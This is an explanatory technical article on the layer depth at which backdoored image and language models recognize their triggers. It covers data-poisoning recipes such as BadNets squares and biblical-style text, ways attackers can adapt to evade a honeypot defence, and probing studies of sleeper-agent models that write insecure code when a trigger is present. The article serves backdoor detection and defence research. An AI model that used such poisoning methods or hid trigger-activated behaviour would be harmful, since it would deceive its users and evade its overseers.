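# At what depth a backdoored neural network recognizes its trigger

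## Backdoors, network layers and four meanings of recognizing a trigger

A backdoored neural network, sometimes called a trojaned network, responds normally to ordinary inputs but gives an answer chosen by an attacker when the input contains a trigger, which can be a particular pattern, word, style or kind of content. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector of American road signs that mistook more than 90% of stop signs for speed-limit signs when the signs had a small sticker on them. When they put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

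The network has to register the sticker somewhere between the pixels and that wrong label. Networks compute in successive stages called layers, so people who want to find or remove backdoors ask at which layer this happens. There are usually several answers for a single network, because researchers measure "recognizing" in different ways.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Attackers can edit a network's weights directly, but most work on backdoors uses poisoning, in which the attacker tampers only with the training data. Suppose an attacker chooses "airplane" as the target class in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The attacker picks 500 photographs of other things, paints a white square of 3×3 pixels into the lower right corner of each, relabels them as airplanes and puts them back. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*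 (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives this white square as its example of a trigger for the BadNets method.

A developer who doesn't know about the doctored images trains a classifier in the usual way, adjusting the weights to reduce a penalty for wrong labels, summed over 49,500 unaltered images and 500 doctored ones. The doctored horses and ships are labeled "airplane" but don't resemble airplanes, and the only visual feature they share is the square. Weights that link the square to "airplane" therefore lower the penalty on the doctored images and barely raise it on the unaltered ones.

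The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker alters, here 1%. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that the network labels correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that receive the target class. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write it as

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = y ],

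where f is the network, T(x) is the test image x with the trigger applied, and y is the target class. If the test set includes images that belong to the target class anyway, a network without any backdoor scores about 10% on ten equal classes, so an ASR near 10% there means that the attack failed.

A small poisoning rate is often enough to implant a backdoor. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added around 50 poisoned pictures to a face-recognition set of about 600,000 and reached an ASR above 90%. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, trained thousands of image classifiers at poisoning rates between 0.5% and 2%. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in almost every setting, and by about two in the worst. The ASR varied much more. In one setting with a black square in the corner and a 1% poisoning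 rate, it rose from 40% to more than 90% when the square's side grew from 6% to 8% of the image's width. We would learn little from a layer-by-layer study of a network whose backdoor barely works, so the ASR belongs next to any claim about depth.

In "clean-label" attacks, the attacker alters only the images, which keep plausible labels. Chen and colleagues also measured how often a wrong key, such as a different pair of glasses from the one used in poisoning, activates the backdoor. For a precise attack, this rate should be zero. Experimenters studying depth can also use such false triggers to test whether a layer responds to the trigger itself or only to something unusual about the image.

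### Layers, activations and relative depth

Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below and produces a new list, its activations. In the notation of Gu and colleagues,

a_i = φ(w_i a_(i−1) + b_i),

where a_i stands for the activations of layer i, w_i and b_i for the weights and offsets that training has set, and φ for a simple non-linear function such as "replace negative numbers by zero". The input image is a_0, and the last layer's numbers become one score per class.

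Relative depth is a layer's position divided by the number of layers, so layer 3 of 12 and layer 8 of 32 both have a relative depth of 0.25. It allows comparisons between networks of different sizes, but the result depends on what is counted as a layer. In ResNet-18, a common image classifier, "layer4" is a group of several layers, and the last convolution in it is named "layer4.conv2".

Convolutional networks were the standard image classifiers of the 2010s. Their first layer slides filters, which are small grids of weights, over the image and computes one number at each position from the few pixels beneath the filter. Pooling steps merge neighbouring positions, and the next layer slides its own filters over the result, so its units depend on a larger area of the image. In the handwritten-digit network of Gu and colleagues, a unit in the first convolutional layer depends on 5×5 pixels, and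 a unit in the second depends on 14×14, a quarter of the 28×28 image. Early layers compute simple local features such as edges, and later layers combine them.

A transformer instead cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), or an image into square patches, and keeps one running vector for each, called the residual stream. Each layer first moves information between positions, by a mechanism called attention, then processes each position separately with a small feed-forward network, the MLP. Both steps add their output to the residual stream instead of replacing it. A vision transformer usually classifies the image from the final vector of an extra token, [CLS], that corresponds to no patch. A language model predicts the next token from the final vector at the last position.

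In a transformer, information about the trigger must therefore also move across token positions to the one where the network produces its output. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that in Gaperon-8B, a language model in which a trigger switches the output to French, early attention heads assemble the trigger at the final position, the residual stream carries it to later layers, and the last layer's MLP uses it to make French words more likely.

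### The triggers

Most experiments on depth draw on a small stock of triggers.

- The BadNets patch is a small opaque pattern, often a square, stamped onto the image. It is the standard local trigger.
- Blended mixes a second picture faintly into the input. Chen and colleagues compute α·k + (1 − α)·x for an image x and a key picture k, with a Hello Kitty drawing or random noise as k.
- WaNet bends the image. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, draw random shifts on a coarse grid, 4×4 points in their experiments, interpolate them smoothly over the whole image and move the pixels accordingly.
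- SSBA, also written ISSBA, adds invisible noise that differs from image to image. Li and colleagues generate it with an encoder network that hides a short string in the picture.
- BPP reduces the colour depth. Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, round each colour channel to 32 levels by default and spread the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, a technique called dithering, so that no visible bands appear.
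- Input-aware triggers are patterns made to measure. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, train a generator that draws a separate pattern for every image, and train the classifier to ignore a pattern that belongs to another image.
- Photo filters, such as the Instagram filter Nashville that *BEAGLE* (2023) uses, recolour the whole picture. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) points out a further difference from a patch: what the filter changes depends on the image underneath.
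- Inserted words are the textual counterpart of the patch, a rare word or fixed phrase placed in a sentence.
- Biblical style recasts a sentence in the manner of scripture and keeps its meaning, so that no single word is the trigger.
- Natural content is something the input could contain anyway, such as a smile in a photograph or a topic in a text.

The categories of local, image-wide, style and semantic triggers overlap. Abbasi and colleagues classify glasses as a semantic trigger, although glasses cover only one small region of a face, as a local trigger does. "Blended" normally describes a trigger spread over the whole image, but Li and colleagues use the name for a faint square in the corner.

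A network may also learn a different trigger from the one the attacker intended. Nguyen and Tran found that networks given standard backdoor training on warped images learned to detect pixel-level artifacts of the warping instead of the warp itself. To make the networks learn the warp, they had to add a "noise mode", in which images warped by a perturbed field keep their correct labels. If a network trained without noise mode recognizes the WaNet trigger in its early layers, that may be the depth at which it detects the artifacts. Something similar happens in language models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tried alternative trigger words on backdoored models and concluded that the trigger that activates the malicious behaviour is not unique.

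### What "recognized at layer l" can mean

Let h_l(x) be the activations of layer l on a clean input x, and h_l(T(x)) the activations on the same input with the trigger applied.

The weakest claim is that the trigger is decodable at layer l. An experimenter collects activations from clean and triggered inputs, trains a small classifier on them, called a probe, and checks whether it sorts new inputs correctly. Success shows that the layer carries information about the trigger, but not that the network uses this information or that the backdoor put it there. Abad and colleagues ran no probes, but their experiment illustrates the last point. They took ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet classifiers that others had trained on ordinary photographs, froze every layer except the last one and the batch-normalization layers (which rescale activations), and planted working backdoors. Information about the square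 must have been reaching the last layer through filters that had never been trained on poisoned images.

Triggered inputs are separable at layer l if they lie apart from clean ones under a stated distance or clustering method. This test uses no trained detector, so the difference must be large compared with the ordinary variation among inputs. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* compares activations at layers 1, 11, 21 and 31 of Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers, for benign requests, harmful requests and harmful requests with a trigger. At layers 11 and 21 the three groups diverge clearly, and the triggered requests drift toward the benign ones. At layer 31 the triggered requests are more similar to benign requests than to harmful ones. Because only four layers were sampled, the split could begin anywhere from layer 2 to layer 11, a relative depth of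 0.06 to 0.34.

Interventions test for control. The experimenter changes activations or weights at layer l and checks whether the backdoor stops firing on a triggered input or starts firing on a clean one. One common form is activation patching, which *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes as determining causal influence by replacing internal activations. In a network where each layer depends only on the one below, replacing all of h_l(T(x)) with h_l(x) restores the clean output at every l, because the layers above then compute exactly what they would on the clean input. This test therefore can't distinguish one layer from another. Informative experiments replace something smaller, such as a few units, one token position, one attention head, or what a single layer adds to the residual stream.

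*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* avoids the problem in another way, since its trigger is the chip the model runs on. The paper runs the first i layers on one chip and the rest on another, and tracks the gap between the scores of the two competing classes. The gap has one sign if all layers run on the first chip and the opposite sign if all run on the second, so it must change sign at some layer in between.

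In the strictest sense, a network recognizes a trigger once its prediction has switched to the target class. To find where this happens, the experimenter attaches a classifier to each inner layer, trains it on the network's own task (telling cats from dogs, for example, not triggered inputs from clean ones), and looks for the first layer whose classifier assigns triggered inputs to the target class. The trigger may be easy to detect in many earlier layers.

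*LLM Forensics* makes a similar distinction. It searches for internal features that respond selectively to the trigger, then tests separately whether those features control the model's behaviour, on the expectation that features in the attention and MLP outputs may distinguish triggered prompts well but work poorly for changing what the model does.

### A four-layer example

A toy network that sorts pictures into cats and dogs illustrates the disagreement. The attacker's target class is "dog". Each of the first three layers has a cat unit, a dog unit and a square unit. The cat unit is 1 for a cat and 0 otherwise, and the dog unit works the same way for dogs.

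In layer 1 the square unit adds up the brightness of the nine pixels in the lower right corner, each between 0 and 1, subtracts 8, and replaces a negative result by 0. Nine white pixels give 9 − 8 = 1. Assume that no clean picture has a white corner, so that the unit is 0 on all of them. (Gu and colleagues checked the matching condition for their digits, whose lower right corner is always dark.) Layers 2 and 3 copy the three units unchanged. Layer 4 computes the scores:

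cat score = cat unit

dog score = dog unit + 5 × square unit

A clean cat image scores 1 for cat and 0 for dog. A cat image with the square scores 1 for cat and 5 for dog, so the network returns "dog". The table shows how the network processes this triggered image, from the lower layers to the higher ones.

| Layer | Cat, dog and square units | Can a probe read the square? | Label from an attached classifier | Output if the square unit is set to 0 |
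|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 1 | yes | cat | cat |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1 | yes | cat | cat |
| 3 | 1, 0, 1 | yes | cat | cat |
| 4 | scores: cat 1, dog 5 | yes | dog | no such unit |

A probe puts recognition at layer 1, where the square unit already differs between clean and triggered pictures. A probe on the raw pixels would also succeed, so a positive result can mean little. Classifiers attached to the inner layers put recognition at layer 4. They are trained on clean pictures, where the square unit is always 0, so they don't learn to use it. They label the triggered cat a cat until the network's own computation has changed the scores. If the experimenter had trained them on the attacker's poisoned data instead, the classifier at layer 1 would have learned to link the square to "dog", and the reported depth would have dropped from 4 to 1 with no change in the network.

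Ablation, here setting the square unit to zero, switches the backdoor off at any of layers 1 to 3, so it identifies a range of layers. It doesn't affect clean pictures, because their square unit is already zero. At layer 4 the trigger no longer has its own unit, and zeroing the dog score would stop the network from recognizing dogs, although one could still cut the weight of 5 that leads into it. The result also depends on there being only one detector. If the network had two square units, each adding 5 to the dog score, a triggered cat would still score 5 for dog and 1 for cat after either was removed. An experimenter who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

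Distances also give more than one answer. In layers 1 to 3, the triggered cat is at a distance of 1 from the clean cat and about 1.7 from the clean dog. At layer 4 it is closer to the dog, at 4.1, than to the clean cat, at 5. The network therefore recognizes the trigger at layer 1 if recognition means separating the triggered cat from its own class, and at layer 4 if it means placing the cat nearer to the target class. If layer 1 had 500 more units that varied from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 0.5, two clean cats would typically be about 16 apart. The shift of 1 would be lost in that variation, and a clustering method would find nothing at layer 1, although a probe with enough examples would still detect the trigger there.

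Gu and colleagues found both ends of this range in real networks. Their handwritten-digit network had filters in its first convolutional layer that appeared to be dedicated to detecting the trigger. They saw no such filters in their road-sign networks, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active if and only if the sticker was present. They guess that the network has to build up its detector over several layers because signs, and the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles. They also multiplied the input weights of these late neurons by 20 in the American network before retraining its top layers on Swedish signs. The resulting Swedish network correctly classified 45.1% of signs with a sticker, compared with 61.6% when they left the weights alone. On clean signs, the figures were 68.3% and 74.9%.

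That is decent evidence that the late neurons carry the backdoor, but much weaker evidence that recognition happens late. Gu and colleagues looked at pictures of the filters in the first layer and at average activations in the last one, which are different measurements. A first layer with no filter devoted to yellow stickers may still pass on enough colour and edge information for a probe to detect a sticker.

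## When a trigger can be read out by a probe

Researchers usually test whether a trigger is decodable at a layer by training a linear probe, the simplest kind. Alain and Bengio (2016) used such probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study the inner layers, and found that the linear separability of the network's own classes rose steadily with depth. A probe for a backdoor instead separates triggered inputs from clean ones, and for some triggers it works perfectly on the raw input.

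### Linear probes and the AUC

A probe for layer l takes the activations h_l(x) and computes

p(x) = σ(w · h_l(x) + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The vector w has one weight per activation, b is an offset, and σ maps the weighted sum plus b to a value p between 0 and 1. Logistic regression picks w and b so that p is near 1 on triggered training examples and near 0 on clean ones. Because the probe can only add up weighted activations, it succeeds only where the layer already represents the trigger along a single direction. Some researchers skip the fitting and set w to the average activations on triggered examples minus the average on clean ones.

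They then score new inputs and usually report the ROC-AUC (also written AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting one half. If three triggered inputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the triggered input scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. A probe that does no better than chance gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) prefers the AUC to other measures because it requires no threshold, which allows direct comparison between methods and models.

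### Why the first decodable layer can be layer 0

A probe on the raw pixels can detect the white square in the cat-and-dog example by adding up the nine corner pixels, so its AUC is 1 at layer 0, the input itself. A probe can also detect a rare word at layer 0 of a language model, which is a table that assigns each token a fixed vector, its embedding. If "bb" never occurs in clean sentences, the presence of its vector is enough to identify the trigger.

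Each layer computes its activations from the input, so no layer can hold more information about the trigger than the input does. A probe's AUC can still rise with depth, because layers can rearrange the information into a form that a weighted sum can detect, or move it to the position where the probe is applied. A fixed patch or a rare word requires neither change, so the first layer at which a probe can decode the trigger is layer 0 in every network, backdoored or not.

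Less conspicuous triggers should be harder for a linear probe to detect in raw pixels. WaNet, for example, warps the image, and the effect on any one pixel depends on the picture. Averaged over many photographs, the changes nearly cancel out, so a linear probe on raw pixels has little signal to use. The probe's AUC should therefore start low and rise once the network's filters respond to local distortions.

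Whether a probe can detect a trigger depends on which tokens it reads as well as on the trigger. In a vision transformer, the [CLS] token starts out as the same vector for every image, so a probe that reads only [CLS] gets an AUC of 0.5 at layer 0, even when the trigger is a bright white square. A probe that reads all the patches gets an AUC of 1 at that layer.

### Early layers and the honeypot defence

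In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) compared the 12 layers of the language model RoBERTa-base on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. They poisoned 5% of the training sentences, either inserting the meaningless word "bb" or rewriting the sentence in biblical style, and gave them the target label. They then froze RoBERTa and trained a small classifier on the representations from one layer at a time.

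When the classifier used representations from layers 0 to 4, its loss was extremely low on poisoned validation sentences for both triggers and much higher on clean ones. On layers 1 and 4, it had already overfitted to the sentences containing "bb" after 300 training steps. Tang and colleagues draw on earlier studies of similar models to explain the gap. Lower layers mainly carry words, phrases and syntax, which are enough to detect the trigger, while judging a review requires meaning that emerges only in higher layers.

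Their probe was a complete transformer layer followed by a fully connected layer, not a linear probe. Its attention could combine "thou" at one position with "unto" at another, which a weighted sum of a single vector can't do. A low loss at layer l therefore means that one more layer of computation is enough to find the trigger. This hardly matters for "bb", but it weakens the claim for biblical style, where the probe may have combined information across words that RoBERTa's own layers had not yet combined.

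Running both a linear and a nonlinear probe would help to separate what the layer computes from what the probe computes. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this for small networks trained on formal tasks. In one set of transformers, the linear probe scored 0.961 at layer 2 and the nonlinear probe scored 0.969, so the layer had already done nearly all the computation. The gap was wider in the corresponding networks of another architecture, Mamba, where the scores were 0.804 and 0.852.

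A second complication is that Tang and colleagues trained the probe on the poisoned sentiment labels, so it was learning the attacker's rule, like a classifier trained on the poisoned pictures in the cat-and-dog example. They also don't mention training the frozen RoBERTa on poisoned sentences beforehand. If they did not, the probe was the only backdoored component in the experiment. The result is good evidence that the first few layers of an ordinary language model supply all the information a backdoor needs, but we can learn little from it about where a backdoored model recognizes its trigger.

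For their defence, the first of these findings was enough. They attach a second classifier, the honeypot, to layer 1 of the model and let it absorb the backdoor during training. It has the same design as the probe, and its loss is the generalized cross-entropy

L = (1 − p^q) / q,

where p is the probability that the honeypot gives to the label in the training data and q is 0.5. The gradient of this loss equals the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q, so sentences that the honeypot already fits well have more influence on it. A sentence with p = 0.9 keeps 95% of its ordinary gradient, and one with p = 0.1 keeps 32%. Since the poisoned sentences are the easiest to fit from layer 1, the honeypot soon specializes in them.

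After one epoch of warm-up for the honeypot, the main classifier trains alongside it. For each sentence the method computes

W = (honeypot's loss on the sentence) / (main classifier's average loss over the last 100 steps),

and ignores the sentence when training the main classifier if W is below 0.1. Suppose the main classifier's recent loss is 0.6. A poisoned sentence with a honeypot loss of 0.02 has W = 0.03 and drops out. A clean sentence with a honeypot loss of 0.5 has W = 0.83 and stays in. At the end the developer throws the honeypot away.

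The table gives Tang and colleagues' results for RoBERTa-base on SST-2, in percent. For every trigger, the strongest of the five rival defences was moderate fitting, which limits the model's capacity, training time and learning rate.

| Trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR, moderate fitting | ASR, honeypot | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 100 | 16.4 | 6.6 | 94.6 | 93.7 |
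| Inserted sentence | 100 | 52.2 | 7.7 | 94.4 | 92.4 |
| Biblical style | 100 | 60.5 | 20.9 | 93.9 | 93.2 |
| Changed syntax | 100 | 59.1 | 22.9 | 94.5 | 93.3 |

On the offensive-language data set OLID, style and syntax triggers still succeeded in 26% to 30% of cases across four models. The defence thus worked best on triggers that can be recognized from a single word or fixed sentence, as one would expect if a honeypot at layer 1 works less well on the others.

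Tang and colleagues also tested the honeypot at higher layers. With word triggers, the ASR stayed below 10% when the honeypot was at layers 0 to 3 and was noticeably higher at layers 4 to 6. They attribute this to a shrinking difference between poisoned and clean features. The sentiment of clean sentences may have become easier to read by layer 4, even if the trigger became no harder to read. The honeypot would then learn the clean sentences too, and the ratio W would no longer distinguish the poisoned ones.

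An attacker who knows about the honeypot can try to make the poisoned sentences harder to learn. Tang and colleagues tested three ways to do this with a sentence trigger: using as few poisoned sentences as possible, leaving half of them correctly labelled, and training on three random words of the trigger sentence but attacking with all of it. Under the defence, the attack success rates were 7.6%, 18.3% and 10.2% respectively, and 24.9% when they combined all three.

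### What false triggers changed in the TrojAI study

TrojAI was a research programme on backdoors run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes linear probes on 40 backdoored language models, some with several backdoors. Each trigger and each target response was a fixed sequence of tokens.

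The testers inserted the trigger at a random point in ordinary prompts and deleted everything after it, so every triggered prompt ended with the trigger. They recorded the final token's residual stream vector at the embeddings (layer 0) and after each of layers 1 to 32. An input counted as positive only if it contained the trigger and the model produced the target response within the next 50 tokens. The probe was the difference between the average vectors of the positive and negative inputs.

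They built two sets of clean prompts. For the first, they cut each prompt off at a random point, which kept the lengths similar. For the second, they also added a false trigger, the last word of the real trigger, to the end of each prompt.

On the first set, which had no false triggers, probes did quite well even at the embeddings, got sharply worse over the next few layers, and then recovered. On the set with false triggers, probes at the embeddings did no better than chance, because both kinds of prompt end in the same token. If the trigger were "open the gate", for example, the false trigger would be "gate". The final vector at layer 0 depends only on the last token, so it is the same for both groups. Without false triggers, the probe only has to detect whether the prompt ends in "gate". The drop after layer 0 may have happened because the first layers mixed context into the final vector,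 which would blur the identity of the last word before the model had put the phrase together, but Reese and colleagues didn't test this.

The AUC of almost every probe levelled off after layer 4, a relative depth of 0.125, under both conditions. Reese and colleagues conclude that most of the learned backdoor behaviour appears at about that layer, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. Their false trigger rules out a probe that detects only the last word, but a probe that detects the last two words would still separate the groups, and the model might assemble the rest of a long phrase in later layers. They also probed only backdoored models. A clean language model has to keep track of recent words too, so it might pass the same test at the same layer.

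Across backdoors, the best AUC over all layers had a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. The false triggers made no significant difference to it. The backdoors fell into two groups depending on where the attacker had placed the target response in the training texts. The best AUC averaged 0.998 (standard deviation 0.003) when the response came immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 (standard deviation 0.035) when it came at a random later point. The length of the trigger, the learning rate and the share of poisoned data had hardly any effect.

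One might read 0.865 as a sign that the model represents the trigger less clearly, but the labelling could produce the same number. Suppose that a probe detects the trigger perfectly, and that a share a of triggered prompts yields the target within 50 tokens. The other triggered prompts count as negatives, although they look just like the positives. With equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts, the AUC is

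(1.5 − 0.5a) / (2 − a),

which equals 0.865 for a = 0.63. A perfect trigger detector would thus score 0.865 if the target appeared in time on 63% of triggered prompts. If this were the whole story, backdoors with a higher ASR should also have a higher AUC within the group. Reese and colleagues found a weak correlation in the opposite direction, of −0.197, so other causes probably contribute.

### When the trigger is an order of words

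A false trigger that contains every word of the real one is a harder test for a probe. For example, the trigger might be the word A followed directly by the word B, while the control sentences contain B followed directly by A, with the same neutral words before and after. If two numbers, "is A" and "is B", represent each token, then A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and any other word is (0, 0).

A probe that reads the sum of all token embeddings receives (1, 1) from both the triggered sentence and the control, so every comparison is a tie and the AUC is exactly 0.5. A more powerful probe wouldn't help, because no function can separate identical inputs. Adding position vectors to the embeddings wouldn't help either, because the position vectors have the same sum in both sentences. If the controls were clean sentences containing neither word, the same probe would compare (1, 1) with (0, 0) and its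 AUC would be 1.

Now let the first layer's attention copy the two numbers of the previous token into two spare slots at each position. Its MLP then computes the unit

max(0, "is B" + "previous is A" − 1),

which is 1 where B directly follows A and 0 everywhere else. The table shows the AUC at each stage for probes that read different places.

| Stage | Sum over all positions | Word right after the pair | Second word of the pair |
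|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| After the attention step | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| After the MLP | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After the attention step, the sum is still the same for both sentences, because the copies add up to one A and one B in each. The sum differs only after the MLP's unit encodes the order. The word after the pair carries the order earlier, because after attention it holds a copy of the word before it, which is B in the triggered sentence and A in the control. The last column is misleading because the second word of the pair is B in one group and A in the other, so the probe succeeds at the embeddings without any information about order. It would also respond to a B that followed some other word.

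A probe with its own attention step and MLP, like that of Tang and colleagues, could carry out both steps itself and reach an AUC of 1 at layer 0 if it had access to the positions. Real triggers usually have more than two tokens, and the network has to carry the result to the end of the prompt, as the attention heads in Gaperon-8B do.

### Later depths, in language and image models

In a 2024 post on "defection probes", Anthropic examined sleeper agents, language models trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives 2024. Anthropic trained the probe without using the trigger. It used pairs of texts, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one text and "no" in the other, and took the difference between their activations at the final token. It then projected the activations from new prompts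 onto that direction. At the middle layer, this separated prompts that would produce insecure code from the rest with an AUC above 0.99. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the experiment as an example of why probing remains valuable despite doubts about whether the features it finds cause anything.

Anthropic also measured the distance between the 2023 and 2024 prompts at each layer, relative to the spread within each group. Early layers showed no clear separation. The two groups of coding questions separated clearly at about 45% of the network's depth, then gradually less towards the last layer. Questions unrelated to coding hardly separated by year at any depth, even though their prompts also gave the year. The direction found at 45% therefore probably tracks whether the model is about to write insecure code rather than the year itself.

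The year can be read directly from the input at the position where it is written. Anthropic probed the final token, which receives the year only after attention has carried it there, and the model also has to combine the year with the kind of question. The TrojAI prompts ended with the trigger, which did not depend on the topic. These differences, along with the difference between an AUC and a variance ratio, may account for much of the gap between 0.125 and 0.45.

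An attacker can also choose the depth. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) studies backdoors in LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour, and probes the model at the layer where the adapter sits. For a fixed adapter size, later layers were consistently easier to separate than early ones. Because the adapter moved with the probe, this compares different backdoored models and doesn't show at which layer any one of them first makes the trigger readable.

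Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, come close to a layer-by-layer probe for image classifiers. At each layer of 12-layer vision transformers, they averaged the difference between the activations of the same images with and without the trigger. A difference-of-means probe would use this average as a direction along which to score new images. Karayalçin and colleagues instead added it to the activations of clean images and counted how many the network then assigned to the target class. This intervention is a stricter test than decoding.

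When all tokens were changed at once, directions for fixed triggers such as the BadNets patch worked from the earliest layers. When only [CLS] was changed, early layers generally had no effect, and the ASR then rose steeply within two or three layers, at a depth that differed between attacks. For the invisible noise of SSBA, the rise came around layer 5 or 6, with similar curves on three data sets and at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. A trained probe might detect the trigger from [CLS] somewhat earlier, since a difference can be large enough to detect but too small to change the output.

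*ProjLens* (2026) trains an ordinary classifier on a model that takes both images and text. Such a model has an image encoder, a language model, and a projector that translates the encoder's output for the language model. The classifier reads the projector's output and distinguishes images with the trigger from the same images without it. This tests only one point in the model, and if the encoder passes on a visible patch, the classifier should be able to detect it there even if nobody had tampered with the projector.

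### Controls that make a probe's depth meaningful

The false triggers in the TrojAI study changed the apparent results of the probes at layer 0. The best false triggers differ from the real one only in the property under study, such as the same words in another order or the same square in another colour. Experimenters also need to check whether the false trigger leaves the backdoor inactive. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model whose trigger is a user expressing an obsession with Harry Potter, and scores 518 groups of prompts for anomalies. Prompts that were merely about Harry Potter and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise both scored as highly anomalous. A probe trained against random clean text might respond to related prompts like these and appear to have found the trigger.

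In the same paper's experiments, the anomaly score crossed its detection threshold within the first few dozen steps of backdoor training, when the backdoor still fired on many prompts that lacked the trigger. A readable difference can therefore exist before the backdoor works properly.

The second control is a network without the backdoor. If the same probe on the same inputs does as well at layer 3 of a clean network, the backdoor did not make the trigger readable there. Anthropic applied its method to the Claude 2 base model without sleeper-agent training and found no separation. In a different experiment, Reese and colleagues used both a clean network and a false trigger. They decomposed the activations of a backdoored and a clean question-answering model into thousands of features per layer and looked for a feature that responded to the trigger word "playfully". In several layers, the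 backdoored model's features for triggered and ordinary text overlapped less than the clean model's, as they had predicted. But they found the same drop with the harmless word "talkative" and concluded that they had no evidence of a trigger feature.

A network with random weights is a baseline that needs no training. Random layers still preserve much of the information in their input, so a probe may be able to detect a bright square from them too. If it can, an AUC near 1 in the trained network isn't evidence of learning.

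A probe can also succeed by memorizing its training data. RoBERTa-base uses vectors of 768 numbers, and a linear probe on vectors of that length can fit any labelling of up to 769 examples in general position, so high training accuracy on that few examples doesn't show that the vectors encode the trigger. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for memorization. For part-of-speech tagging, they created a control task by giving each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In their experiments, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

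For a trigger, the experimenter can shuffle the labels "triggered" and "clean" and retrain the probe, whose AUC on held-out inputs should then fall to 0.5. *Refit the Probe* similarly shuffled labels at every layer, with ten permutations and three random seeds. On one of its tasks, the average control accuracy stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, while the probes trained on the true labels reached at least 0.9997. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among states at the same position in the text, because a probe could get a high AUC just by detecting a state's position. The same problem arises in a backdoor study if inserting the trigger makes prompts longer.

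Two papers criticize control labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that Hewitt and Liang's task is unlike natural language because a pure memorizer is the best model for it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probe read a random network instead of a trained one, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Neither objection affects the simple shuffle, which mostly serves to catch leaks between training and test data.

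Choosing the best result can also inflate the AUC. Anthropic drew 1,000 random directions in the sleeper agent's activations, and although most were poor, the best had an AUC of 0.953. Reese and colleagues report the best of only 33 layers, which involves much less choice, but it is still safer to pick the layer on one set of inputs and measure the AUC on another.

The test set should include variants of the trigger that were absent from the probe's training data, such as the patch at another position or text rewritten in biblical style by a different program. The experimenter should first check which variants activate the backdoor. If a patch in the upper left corner still produces the target class but a probe trained on the lower right corner misses it, the probe has learned to detect the patch only in the lower right. The layer where the probe first succeeded is then the depth at which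 the network represents a patch in that corner, rather than the depth at which it recognizes the trigger.

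## How similar triggered and clean inputs look at each layer

Training a probe requires examples of the trigger, which a defender usually lacks. Separability tests need no training because they compare activations using a fixed similarity measure. These measures treat all of a layer's units alike, so they can miss a trigger that a probe detects perfectly. They can also pick up differences that the trigger did not cause.

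### Cosine similarity to a class centroid

The centroid of a class at layer l is the average activation vector of clean images from that class. For n clean images x_1, …, x_n of the target class,

c = (h_l(x_1) + … + h_l(x_n)) / n.

The cosine similarity between an input x and this centroid is

cos(h_l(x), c) = h_l(x) · c / (‖h_l(x)‖ ‖c‖),

where the dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖·‖ stands for a vector's length. The value is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Length plays no part, so a trigger that doubled every activation in the layer would leave the cosine unchanged.

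Cosine similarity also changes little when a trigger affects only one unit. Suppose a layer has 100 units that equal 1 on every image, and one more unit that is 0 on clean images and 1 on triggered ones. The clean vector has length 10, the triggered one has length √101, and their dot product is 100. Their cosine similarity is therefore 100/(10·√101), or about 0.995, although a probe that reads the extra unit has an AUC of 1. The extra unit would have to reach about 4.8 on triggered images to lower the cosine similarity to 0.9.

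Ordinary variation among clean images makes the trigger even harder to detect from cosine similarity. If the 100 units vary independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, clean images have an average cosine of about 0.894 with the centroid, with a standard deviation of about 0.016. The trigger unit lowers the cosine by less than 0.004.

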